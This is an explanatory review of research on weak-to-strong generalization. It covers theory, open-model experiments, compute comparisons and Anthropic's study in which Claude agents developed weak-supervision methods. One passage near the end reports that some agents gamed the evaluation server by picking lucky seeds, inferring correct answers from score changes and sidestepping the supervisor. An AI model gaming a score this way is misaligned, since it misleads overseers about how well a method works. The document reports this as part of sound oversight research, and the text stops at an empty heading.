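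The theorem also suggests choosing between several trained students by subtracting each one's misfit from its supervisor's error and taking the student with the lowest result. On one molecular dataset, this rule picked the best of eight students. On another, it picked the fourth best, which had an error of 5.0, compared with 3.8 for the best. Some of the calculated bounds were negative, which is impossible for a squared error, so the extra error terms were far from negligible. The rule also needs some correct labels to estimate the supervisors' errors.

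A bigger limitation is that the theorem doesn't fit OpenAI's setup, in which the language tasks were yes-or-no questions and the main experiments fine-tuned whole models. In regression, when the student can represent the truth, any disagreement with the supervisor moves the student towards the truth, but in classification it also matters which questions the supervisor gets wrong. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, with misfit measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The student in that proof is a weighted mixture of several classifiers on top of a fixed representation, a training recipe that the paper calls "somewhat non-standard". Neither theorem covers full fine-tuning of a language model. However, the first paper found the same pattern in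 simulations with three kinds of non-convex student, so convexity may not be essential.

### Models that make different mistakes

Misfit can be measured only after the student is trained. Goel and colleagues looked for a way to predict the gain beforehand, and proposed using the similarity of the two models' mistakes. They reasoned that a student can learn more from a supervisor whose knowledge differs from its own.

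Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. The team's measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), corrects for this:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, add up these products over the options, and then average over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models of the same quality would reach by chance. For yes-or-no questions,

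c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. If two fully confident models are 80% and 70% accurate, chance agreement is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. If they actually agree on 81% of questions, κ is 0.19 / 0.38 = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the models' errors overlap no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means they overlap less.

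The supervisors were Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-2, and the students were Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. All are open-weight. For each of the 12 pairs on each of the 15 datasets, the researchers measured κ between the supervisor and the student before the student trained on weak labels, then compared it with the student's improvement. The correlation was −0.85, so students tended to improve more where their errors differed more from the supervisor's.

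However, "improvement" here means the student's final accuracy minus its own starting accuracy, not its lead over the supervisor. A student that starts ten points behind its supervisor and merely copies it gains about ten points. When the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which is the more relevant figure for weak-to-strong generalization. It is still statistically significant, but similarity then accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation in improvement.

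Goel and colleagues add that similarity depends mostly on the task. On any one dataset, κ differs little between the 12 pairs. The data therefore behave more like 15 observations than 180, and are better evidence about which tasks suit weak supervision than about which supervisor to choose. Some other property of the tasks could cause both the low similarity and the large improvement. For example, a student that has not yet learned a task and is nearly guessing will have a κ close to zero with any supervisor and the most room to improve. The researchers say they have shown only a correlation.

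They also discarded three smaller supervisors, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and SmolLM 1.7B. On some tasks these models were less accurate than the untrained student, and training on their labels made the student worse. The reported correlation therefore doesn't cover supervisors this weak.

To find the source of the improvement, the team also trained each strong model on correct labels, then sorted the test questions by whether that version and the supervisor each answered correctly. The shares in the table follow from the paper's average accuracies.

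| Supervisor | Strong model trained on correct labels | Share of questions | Weak-to-strong student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76% | 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 72% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | 12% |

The second row is the best evidence for elicitation. The supervisor's labels were wrong on these questions, yet the student usually gave the answer the strong model could reach with correct labels. The researchers attribute the third row to knowledge that passed from supervisor to student. Multiplying each row's share by its accuracy shows that the second row contributes about seven percentage points to the student's overall accuracy and the third about one. Elicitation therefore matters much more in these experiments, although the researchers emphasize the supervisor's complementary knowledge.

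Goel and colleagues also argue that the usual strong ceiling is too low. A student that combined everything its supervisor and the ceiling model got right would score 89.2%, about three points above the ceiling. But they found that fine-tuning the same model on a different half of the data changes about 11% of its answers. If two such copies were equally accurate, each would be right where the other was wrong on about 5% of all questions, so combining their correct answers would raise the score by more than three points. The higher ceiling could therefore reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

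### Predicting the shortfall from internal representations

A measure based on a model's answers cannot show what the model could learn with more training. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared the models' internal representations instead. They object that the misfit theorem assumes the student has a good representation and leaves out the supervisor's. Their theory includes both and predicts how far the student will fall short of its ceiling.

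The theory starts from each model's principal representations, the main directions in which its internal numbers vary from one input to another. A simple classifier or regression on top of the model can easily learn patterns along these directions. Other patterns are hard for it to learn. In an idealised version, let P_w and P_s be the operations that keep only the patterns that the weak and strong models can learn, and let y be the correct answers. Then

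supervisor = P_w y

student = P_s P_w y

ceiling = P_s y

shortfall = ceiling − student = P_s (y − P_w y)

The expression in brackets is everything the supervisor missed. The student inherits only the part that lies within its own main directions. The important quantity is therefore the overlap between what the weak model cannot learn and what the strong model can. Researchers can calculate this overlap from the two models' representations of the inputs, without the correct answers that PGR always requires.

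A two-dimensional example shows why a more flexible student is not always better. The correct answers are represented by an arrow of length 1, and the supervisor can express only multiples of an arrow 30 degrees away. Its best attempt has a squared error of sin²(30°) = 0.25. A student that can express every arrow in the plane and is trained on that attempt copies it exactly, so its error is also 0.25. A student that can express only multiples of the correct arrow cannot fully reproduce the supervisor's mistake, and the same training leaves it with an error of sin⁴(30°), or about 0.06. Both students would reach zero error if trained on correct labels.

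The theory also covers benign overfitting, in which a student reproduces the wrong labels in its training data but still outperforms its supervisor on new questions. The student can memorise individual mistakes without affecting its other answers if those mistakes do not line up with its main directions. Explanations based only on the student's failure to fit the weak labels do not cover this case.

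Xue and colleagues tested the overlap measure on eight datasets, using 150 small transformers for molecular prediction and 52 large language models for five language tasks. It correlated strongly with the students' performance, including when the researchers fine-tuned entire language models. The measure predicts trends, such as which supervisor will bring a given student closest to its ceiling, but a developer would still need correct answers to know how accurate that student is. Calculating it also requires access to the models' internal representations, which the developers of closed models often do not provide. For this kind of research, many open models were more useful than one very capable private model.

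### Two accounts from 2026

Two papers from May 2026 examine how the student acquires a useful representation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, claim that weak-to-strong generalization requires pretraining. In their mathematical model, a task is a direction in a d-dimensional space. A student that starts in a random direction has an overlap of only about 1/√d with the correct one, or 0.01 if d is 10,000. They show that, for sufficiently hard tasks, such a student learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d.

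They represent pretraining by a simple statistical method that finds the main direction in unlabelled data. If this direction is close enough to the correct one for the task, fine-tuning on weak labels moves the student closer to it, until the supervisor's bias stops progress. The proof guarantees success only if the student starts within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the correct direction, depending on the network's activation function. In simulations, students succeeded from as far as 50 degrees away. Very long fine-tuning made them worse again, as in OpenAI's experiments.

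Yao and colleagues then tested two public language models using versions saved during pretraining, called checkpoints. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B and 317 of OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The supervisors were models from the same families with about one billion parameters. The task was reward modelling on two public datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Each student was a linear layer trained on top of a frozen checkpoint. Students using early checkpoints did worse than the supervisor. Those using later checkpoints did better, and then accuracy levelled off and fluctuated.

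The researchers call this a phase transition, which makes the failures sound more surprising than they are. The researchers describe the first 15 Pythia checkpoints as a period of failure, but Pythia's developers saved checkpoints very frequently at the start, so those 15 cover only about 3% of pretraining. A seven-billion-parameter model that has barely begun pretraining is not a strong model in any useful sense, so a fully pretrained supervisor should beat it.

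The student's accuracy also closely followed that of a linear probe on the same checkpoint, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data. Probe accuracy was a better predictor than pretraining loss. But the student is a linear layer on a frozen model, so the two measurements are closely related by design. The result would be more informative if it also held for PGR or for students trained by full fine-tuning. The paper also acknowledges theoretical work in which the effect appears without any pretraining, and limits its claim to large language models.

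This experiment requires hundreds of intermediate versions of a model, saved during training. Those versions are public for Pythia and OLMo, but an outsider could not have run the experiment on GPT-4, even with permission to fine-tune the finished model.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied two-layer networks mathematically and checked the results on synthetic data, without using public language models. In their setup, pretraining has identified a small subspace that contains the right feature for each task, but not the feature itself. They prove that the strong model can then learn the feature from weak labels. The number of examples it needs grows roughly as s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the subspace, and does not depend on the much larger input dimension, d. With s = 100 and d = 10,000, s^(3/2) is 1,000, though the formula omits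 constants and logarithmic factors. This result gives a precise form to the elicitation hypothesis, with weak labels helping the model find a feature that pretraining had only partly identified.

They also prove that the student keeps its features for other tasks, provided those tasks have more neurons than the target task, whereas standard fine-tuning on the target makes the student forget features that resemble the target's. But the two procedures differ in several ways. The weak-to-strong procedure takes training inputs from the strong model's own distribution and applies a nonlinear transformation to the supervisor's outputs, while the standard procedure uses inputs from the whole space and the true reward for the task. The benefit may come from the choice of inputs or the transformation rather than from weak supervision itself. The theorem also does not guarantee that the student becomes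 more accurate than its supervisor on the target task, because the theorem's bound on the student's error cannot go below the supervisor's error.

### What the accounts predict for much larger students

None of these accounts gives a simple forecast for students far larger than those tested. In the misfit theorem, the √ε term shrinks as the student's best achievable accuracy improves, so the lower bound on the gain gets closer to the misfit. But the theorem does not predict how large the misfit will be. A larger student might have a better representation and fit fewer of its supervisor's errors, or it might be flexible enough to fit them all. The overlap theory is also ambiguous about size. Under it, students do best when their main directions capture the task and little else, and a larger model could be closer to that or further from it.

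Research on error similarity gives some reason for pessimism. Across 130 language models on a public leaderboard, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If a supervisor and its student follow the same trend, the student will have less to gain. But the researchers compared models of similar capability, whereas a weak supervisor and a strong student differ widely in capability by design. The pretraining study found that students of a fixed size stopped improving well before pretraining ended, which does not show what a larger model would do. Yao and colleagues leave frontier models to future work.

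Nobody appears to have published a direct test of any of these accounts on a student at GPT-4's level. The closest evidence is OpenAI's finding that larger students copy fewer of their supervisors' errors. On language tasks, this finding fits the idea that gains grow with disagreement. The chess results do not fit that idea, but the misfit theorem does not cover chess moves.

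## Whether open weights can test the findings that depended on size

In July 2024, seven months after OpenAI's study, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open base model probably trained with more compute than GPT-4. Outsiders have since had models large enough to test the findings that OpenAI saw only with large students or large gaps between supervisor and student. But the open studies with the largest students used mathematics tasks, where the confidence loss does not easily apply, and most of their supervisors were only about ten times smaller than the students.

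### Open models on OpenAI's compute scale

Placing open models on OpenAI's plots requires an estimate of GPT-4's total compute, because OpenAI has not published the figure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, gives a rough estimate of about 2 × 10^25 operations. It gives a likely range of 1 to 4 × 10^25 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose compute it describes as similar to GPT-4's. Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes that developers often do not report such numbers plainly.

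The shares below are calculated, not published measurements. Each is 6 × parameters × training tokens, divided by 2 × 10^25, using the developers' rounded parameter and token counts.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Pythia | 2023 | 70 million | 0.3 trillion | 1.3 × 10^20 | 0.0006% |
| Largest Pythia | 2023 | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^22 | 0.1% |
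| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 4% |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 190% |

If GPT-4 used only 10^25 operations, every share doubles, and Falcon 180B reaches 38%. If it used 4 × 10^25, every share halves, and Llama 3.1 405B falls to 95%. In both cases, open models were well short of GPT-4's compute in December 2023 and had roughly caught up by July 2024. If compute is the right measure, OpenAI's head start on its large-scale results was therefore about seven months.

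Llama 3.1 405B used about 300,000 times as much training compute as the smallest Pythia model, a range of five and a half orders of magnitude. OpenAI's models spanned seven, though newer open models may have widened the open range. The shortfall is at the low end, since OpenAI's smallest model used a ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10^18 operations, and the smallest Pythia used 60 times that.

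Models at the bottom of the range take little compute to train. A model with 130 million parameters trained on 2.6 billion tokens needs about 2 × 10^18 operations, which a graphics card sustaining 10^14 operations per second would finish in under six hours. The chip company Cerebras had also released seven suitable models in March 2023, ranging from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest used roughly 14,000 times as much compute as the smallest. An outsider could have drawn OpenAI's curves over four orders of magnitude of compute with these models alone, but only up to about 0.1% of GPT-4's compute.

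### What it costs to mix families

To get from Pythia's level to GPT-4's, a researcher has to combine models from different families. The three sizes of Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) were trained on similar amounts of text, so they cover only a 50-fold range in compute. Models on a curve from Pythia to Llama would differ in architecture, training text and age as well as size. The two families also leave a gap, since Pythia ends at 0.1% of GPT-4's training compute and Llama 3.1 starts at about 4%. If PGR jumped across that gap, no one could tell whether size was the cause.

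Compute is also a poor predictor of ability across model families. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B are at almost the same point on OpenAI's compute scale, although Llama 2 70B has nearly nine times as many parameters and Llama 3 8B was trained on more than seven times as much text.

A researcher can avoid some of this by keeping one supervisor fixed, from any family, and varying the student only within Llama 3.1. The change in PGR from 8 to 405 billion parameters would then come mostly from size. The curve would be short, but it would cover the end of the scale where OpenAI saw its largest effects. A pair with a huge gap can also show whether a method works at that gap, even if it can't show a clean trend.

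Newer models carry more risk of pretraining leakage. OpenAI's 22 datasets and years of web pages discussing them were already public when Meta collected the text for Llama 3.1.

### Where EleutherAI's pair belongs

When EleutherAI compared its weak confidence-loss result with OpenAI's curves, it placed each model by assuming a two-trillion-parameter GPT-4 and training text that grows in proportion to parameters. A model with N parameters then has this share of GPT-4's compute:

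share = (N / 2 trillion)²

EleutherAI's estimate puts Llama 3 8B at 1.6 × 10^-5 of GPT-4's compute and the half-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor at about 6 × 10^-8. But Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, which is far more than if training data had grown in proportion to parameters. Its actual compute was about 4% of GPT-4's, over 2,000 times EleutherAI's estimate.

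Both methods put the student and supervisor roughly two orders of magnitude apart. EleutherAI's rule gives a gap of 256 times. It is less clear how much text Alibaba used to train Qwen, but anything from one to four trillion tokens gives a gap of 60 to 240 times.

The correction weakens the idea that EleutherAI's student was too small for the confidence loss to help, because Llama 3 8B belongs in the upper part of OpenAI's scale when measured by compute. The supervisor and student might instead have been too close in size, since Burns and colleagues also found little benefit in that case. Or the weight α may have been too low, since EleutherAI used 0.5 and OpenAI used 0.75 for its largest students.

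I would not put much weight on 4% either, if the question is what the student knows.

Training a small model on more and more text brings diminishing returns, so an eight-billion-parameter model is probably less capable than a larger one trained with the same compute. Better training data has the opposite effect. Llama 3 8B likely falls somewhere between the two estimates.

Each explanation needs a different experiment. If the student was too small, the next test needs a larger student. If the gap between student and supervisor was too narrow, a researcher could keep Llama 3 8B as the student and use the smallest Pythia as supervisor, which widens the gap to a factor of about 5,700 at almost no cost.

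One existing result counts against the gap explanation. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, GPT-2 supervised models of up to eight billion parameters, and the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning. OpenAI did not publish GPT-2's token count, but if the supervisor was the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, the compute gap between it and Llama 3.1 8B was about 10,000-fold even assuming GPT-2 was trained on 100 billion tokens. However, the paper is mainly about test data that differ from the training data, so its averages are not a close match for OpenAI's experiment.

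### Students with about 70 billion parameters

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) used Llama 2 70B as the student and Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B as supervisors. The tasks were school mathematics problems from GSM8K and harder competition problems from MATH. The supervisors wrote full solutions, and the student trained on them. The researchers did not use the confidence loss because it does not extend naturally to open-ended answers.

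These are the GSM8K scores with Gemma 2B, the weakest supervisor:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2B (supervisor) | 25.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, naive fine-tuning | 29.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, four of Gemma's solutions in the prompt | 56.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on filtered solutions | 56.0% |
| The same model after preference optimization | 64.5% |

Llama 2 70B solved almost twice as many problems when prompted with four of Gemma's unchecked solutions as when fine-tuned on thousands of them. This bears on one of OpenAI's size-dependent findings, that prompting with weakly labelled examples matches or beats naive fine-tuning in the largest students. Llama 2 70B could evidently solve many of these problems already, and naive fine-tuning taught it to write solutions like Gemma's, most of which were wrong.

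The result did not carry over to a harder test. When Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B on OlympicArena, a set of olympiad questions, the larger model scored 8.6% (27 of 313 questions) with prompting and 12.5% (39 questions) with naive fine-tuning. The supervisor scored 11.8% (37 questions), two fewer correct answers than the fine-tuned model.

Yang, Ma and Liu conclude that naive fine-tuning is inadequate for reasoning, partly because a student supervised by Gemma scored 10.0% on MATH, below Gemma's own 11.6%. That is 50 correct answers out of 500, compared with 58, a difference that chance could easily explain. The large difference between prompting and fine-tuning on GSM8K is much better evidence for their conclusion.

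Their own method first has the student answer each training question with a few of the supervisor's solutions in its prompt. They keep the questions on which student and supervisor reach the same final answer. On GSM8K, 88% to 92% of the answers they kept were correct. On MATH, so few answers matched that they added some unfiltered ones. Only 25% to 46% of the answers in that set were correct, and the improvement was much smaller than on GSM8K.

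The improved student then answers every question ten times. If at least six answers agree, the researchers treat that answer as correct and train the student to prefer solutions that reach it. In one question, Bob has ten roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The supervisor overlooked "twice" and answered 15, while the student repeatedly answered 25, so the researchers used the supervisor's solution as the example to avoid.

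Like the confidence loss, this lets a confident student overrule its supervisor. The GSM8K results also follow the pattern OpenAI saw, in which the student gains more from overruling a weaker supervisor. With one form of preference optimization, the student improved by 8.5 points under Gemma (which scored 25% itself), 3.6 under Llama 2 7B (34%) and 2.6 under Mistral (60%). But the student with the weakest supervisor also started lowest and had the most room to improve, and three supervisors from three developers are too few to establish a trend.

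*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports higher PGRs with students of similar size. The researchers used 64 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each to fine-tune all the parameters of Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek 67B. The supervisors were the small chat models from the same families.

| Supervisor → student | Test | Supervisor | Naive student | Best student | Ceiling | Naive PGR | Best PGR |
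|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct → 70B | GSM8K | 74.8% | 75.2% | 81.5% | 80.4% | 0.07 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct → 70B | MATH | 23.8% | 27.2% | 35.2% | 33.2% | 0.36 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat → 67B | GSM8K | 48.4% | 62.4% | 72.9% | 75.7% | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat → 67B | MATH | 11.4% | 16.8% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 0.66 | 1.27 |

(The paper's text gives 18.2% for the naive Llama student on MATH, but its tables and its PGR of 0.36 both imply 27.2%.)

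The best students came from a two-stage method. In the first stage, the supervisor answers each question ten times, and the researchers keep only the questions on which its answers mostly agree. This makes the labels more accurate but discards hard questions. As the filter became stricter, the average difficulty of the MATH questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale. When the researchers kept only unanimous answers, the Llama student scored 22.6% on MATH, below its supervisor. In the second stage, the newly trained student answers the discarded questions, and the researchers add its consistent answers to the training set and retrain the original base model on the expanded set.

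EleutherAI had found no consistent benefit from training on a student's own labels. The second stage here also failed without a filter. In the best GSM8K setting, adding only the consistent answers raised accuracy from 80.1% to 81.5%, but adding all the answers lowered it to 78.8%.

The naive results provide little evidence about whether PGR rises with student size. The two students have almost the same number of parameters and a similar gap to their supervisors, yet their naive PGRs on GSM8K are 0.07 and 0.51. Both gaps are only about tenfold in compute, much smaller than the gaps of several orders of magnitude at which OpenAI saw its most striking results.

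### How PGR can exceed 1

On GSM8K, the best Llama student's PGR is

(81.50 − 74.8) / (80.36 − 74.8) = 6.70 / 5.56 ≈ 1.21

The student beat its ceiling by 1.1 points, or 15 of the 1,319 test questions. Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling intuitively as "everything the strong model knows", but for mathematics it is the strong model's score after training to imitate reference solutions, which may not be the best way to draw out what the model can do. If a better method raised the ceiling to 90%, the same student would have a PGR of 0.44.

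The supervised student also learned from different text. It trained partly on its own solutions, and Yang, Ma and Liu found that students generally did better when trained on their own solutions than on the supervisor's solutions to the same questions. They suggest that models learn more easily from text that resembles their own. The supervisor was a finished chat model that Meta had trained extensively to answer questions well. Its solutions could pass on some of the benefit of that training, which the ceiling model never received.

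Selection and chance probably inflated the figure as well. The 81.5% is the highest score from 24 filter settings. A score near 80% on this test has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which is 0.2 in PGR because the gap is so narrow. The 16 settings that used both stages averaged 80.6%, almost exactly the ceiling. The method seems to bring this student up to the ceiling, but the evidence that it exceeds the ceiling is weak.

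A larger test of the DeepSeek pair supports the same conclusion. On 500 MATH questions, the best student had a PGR of 1.27, and seven of 13 settings beat the ceiling. On 5,000 questions, the same student's PGR was 1.07, and only three settings beat the ceiling. On GSM8K, where the DeepSeek gap was large, at 27 points, the best two-stage PGR stayed below 1.

A student can also exceed its ceiling because it receives information the ceiling model lacks. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a weak model attempt multi-step tasks, such as acting in a simulated environment. The environment scored every attempt, and the strong model learned from the points where successful and failed attempts diverged. It outperformed a strong model that had only imitated expert demonstrations. But the environment's scores gave the student reliable feedback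 in addition to weak supervision, and that feedback would be missing in the case that motivated OpenAI's study.

Other studies use a more demanding ceiling. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) compares its students with models trained by reinforcement learning. Teachers with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters supervised students with 7 to 32 billion, and the students recovered up to 94% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. A PGR measured against that ceiling is not comparable with one measured against imitation of reference solutions.

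### The tests still missing

Small open studies give mixed evidence on whether naive PGR rises with student size. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, average PGR was higher for the larger Qwen2.5 and Llama students than for the smaller ones. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, an older Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters supervised two larger ones on SciQ's science questions. Student accuracy was 87.3% at seven billion parameters and 88.6% at 14 billion, but PGR fell from 0.56 to 0.49 because the ceiling rose faster. Within each family, the largest student is at most 15 times the size of the smallest.

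None of these studies measured PGR against student size over four or more orders of magnitude of compute. The open-weight comparisons of the confidence loss with naive fine-tuning, by EleutherAI and in two later papers, used students no larger than about eight billion parameters. The studies with 70-billion-parameter students did not use the confidence loss on yes-or-no questions.

The code and models needed for such a test are public. The example command in the code from Burns and colleagues applies the confidence loss to two neighbouring sizes of GPT-2, where their results suggest it would not help, but users can easily choose other pairs. If the smallest Pythia supervised Llama 3 70B, the student would have about 50,000 times the supervisor's training compute and roughly a third of GPT-4's. Even in December 2023, outsiders could have tried the loss on Llama 2 70B, at 4% of GPT-4's compute,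 or Falcon 180B, at 19%, to see whether it began to help at those scales.

Cost is now a more plausible obstacle than access. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, so a researcher needs 11 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each just to hold it. Low-rank adaptation keeps the additional memory for training small, and a 70-billion-parameter student takes up about a sixth as much memory as the 405B model. Fine-tuning models of this size is expensive for a university group but far cheaper than pretraining a frontier model.

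## Whether results from small open models carry over to production models

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that new weak-to-strong methods worked very well on a pair of small open models, but that one of the methods produced no statistically significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. Wen and colleagues developed the methods with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. Two of the five researchers, Kirchner and Leike, came from OpenAI's 2023 team. Although Anthropic had its own frontier models, the researchers did nearly all of this work on open ones.

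The choice of models was partly a matter of policy. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the study's announcement, explains that every project in the company's Fellows Program, which supported part of the work, uses open-weight models. There were also scientific reasons: the gap between the two models was large, the supervisor was better than chance, and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

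### Two researchers and nine agents

The main task was reward modelling. Training data came from two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test combined unseen examples from these with examples from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so that a method could not score well just by working on data similar to its training data.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods. The first trained the strong model on the weak labels, as in OpenAI's study, and the second trained it only on the labels the supervisor was confident about. The third built labels from the strong model's own unprompted judgements, without using the supervisor. The fourth used reinforcement learning to train the strong model to write critiques that helped the supervisor judge the replies. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23.

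Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each agent could write code, train models and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR, and the agents shared their findings on a forum. After five more days and 800 cumulative hours of work, the best PGR was 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The researchers had given each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

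The agents had an advantage over the researchers because they began with the researchers' code for the four methods and ran far more experiments. The comparison is more useful as evidence about the small models. A PGR of 0.23 after a week of expert tuning was far below the limit of what weak supervision can do with this pair, but it could easily have been mistaken for that limit.

### The best method described in detail

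Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods step by step, the best of which had a PGR of 0.93. They do not explain how the method that reached 0.97 differed from it.

The 0.93 method starts with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns, the first author of OpenAI's study, had published with others in 2022. The strong model processes each pair of replies in both orders. The agents trained a linear probe on each layer to find a direction in the model's internal representations that gives confident answers and reverses them when the replies are swapped. They kept the probe with the lowest loss. This step needs no labels, but it doesn't determine which side of the direction means "better", so the method picks the side that agrees with most of the supervisor's weak labels.

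The next step decides how often each example appears in training. If c_p is the probe's confidence in its answer and c_w is the supervisor's, the weight is

w = max(c_p, c_w) if the two agree

w = ε × min(c_p, c_w) if they disagree

where ε is a small number. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 and an ε of 0.1, an example on which they agree has a weight of 0.9, and one on which they disagree has 0.07, so the first turns up about 13 times as often. The student then makes one pass over this resampled data, using the supervisor's probabilities as its targets.

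After that, the supervisor's labels play no further part. The method adjusts the student by an evolution strategy, which means trying small random changes to its trainable parameters and moving towards those that raise a score. The score is the average, over 200 unlabelled training examples, of

(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|

Here p is the student's probability that reply A is better when A comes first, and p′ is its probability that B is better when B comes first. The first factor rewards consistency between the two orders, and the second rewards confidence. A student with p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.1 scores 0.8 on that example. If it instead prefers whichever reply comes first, with p and p′ both 0.9, it scores 0.16.

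The whole procedure runs 16 times from different random seeds, and the final answer combines the 16 students' predictions after dropping the most extreme ones. An average of 16 models is usually more accurate than one, so if the ceiling was the score of a single model, some of the gain came from averaging.

This method draws mostly on what the student already represents, and the weak labels supply the direction. That fits the elicitation hypothesis well. But the method is limited because its consistency score needs two options to swap, which a request to write a program doesn't have.

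### How far to trust the 0.97

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test set worked as a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Picking the best of many noisy scores overstates how good the winner is. The best of 100 equally good runs will score, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above their true level. If random variation in PGR had a standard deviation of 0.05 (an invented figure), the winner's score would be about 0.13 too high. An error that large would be serious when comparing two of the agents' methods, but it would explain little of the rise from 0.23.

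Some agents also gamed the score. They chose lucky random seeds, or worked out a few correct answers by changing single predictions and watching how the score moved. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and skipped the supervisor. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, so they may have missed others.

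A better check is to apply the methods to tasks the agents did not use to develop them. The researchers tested two of the methods on mathematics and coding tasks, where the model had to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves.

| Method | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second | 0.75 | Below zero |

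The best human-tuned method scored only about half of 0.47 on coding. So the best method carried over to new data, with a large loss in one of the two cases. The second method made the coding student worse. Wen and colleagues think this happened because it relied heavily on the strong model's judgements before training, which were much worse on code than on mathematics. All of these tests used the same two Qwen models, so they provide no evidence about other pairs.

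### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

For the production trial, the researchers moved one method to Claude Sonnet 4 and trained the model with Anthropic's production systems on a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Their best configuration gained half a point on held-out examples, which was within the noise.

Accounts of the trial differ on which method was tested. Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeated that the best method had failed. But in their technical post, Wen and colleagues identify it as a method with a PGR of 0.78 on the small pair, well below the top scores, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on a production model.

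The 0.78 method treats the supervisor as an unreliable witness. It first asks the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders. From these answers it calculates q, the strong model's initial probability that reply A is better. It also estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of example. Let r be the chance that the supervisor picks A when A really is better, and s the chance that it picks A when B is better. If the supervisor picks A, Bayes' rule gives

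P(A is better) = rq / (rq + s(1 − q))

The student trains on these corrected probabilities. Its own predictions then help to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability, and the procedure repeats once more.

Suppose r is 0.8 and s is 0.3. If the strong model leans clearly towards B, with q = 0.2, the corrected probability for A is 0.4, and the method changes the supervisor's label from A to B. If the strong model is nearly undecided, with q = 0.45, the corrected probability is 0.69, and the label stays the same. With these values of r and s, the method changes the label only when q is below 0.27. If the strong model is never that confident, the method changes no labels, and the student trains on something close to the original weak labels.

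Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to Claude's preferences between the replies in the production data, which were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they asked in the wrong way, since they had the model answer with a single letter, A or B. They did not try letting it reason first, or comparing the probabilities it assigned to the replies themselves.

### Why the gain may have disappeared

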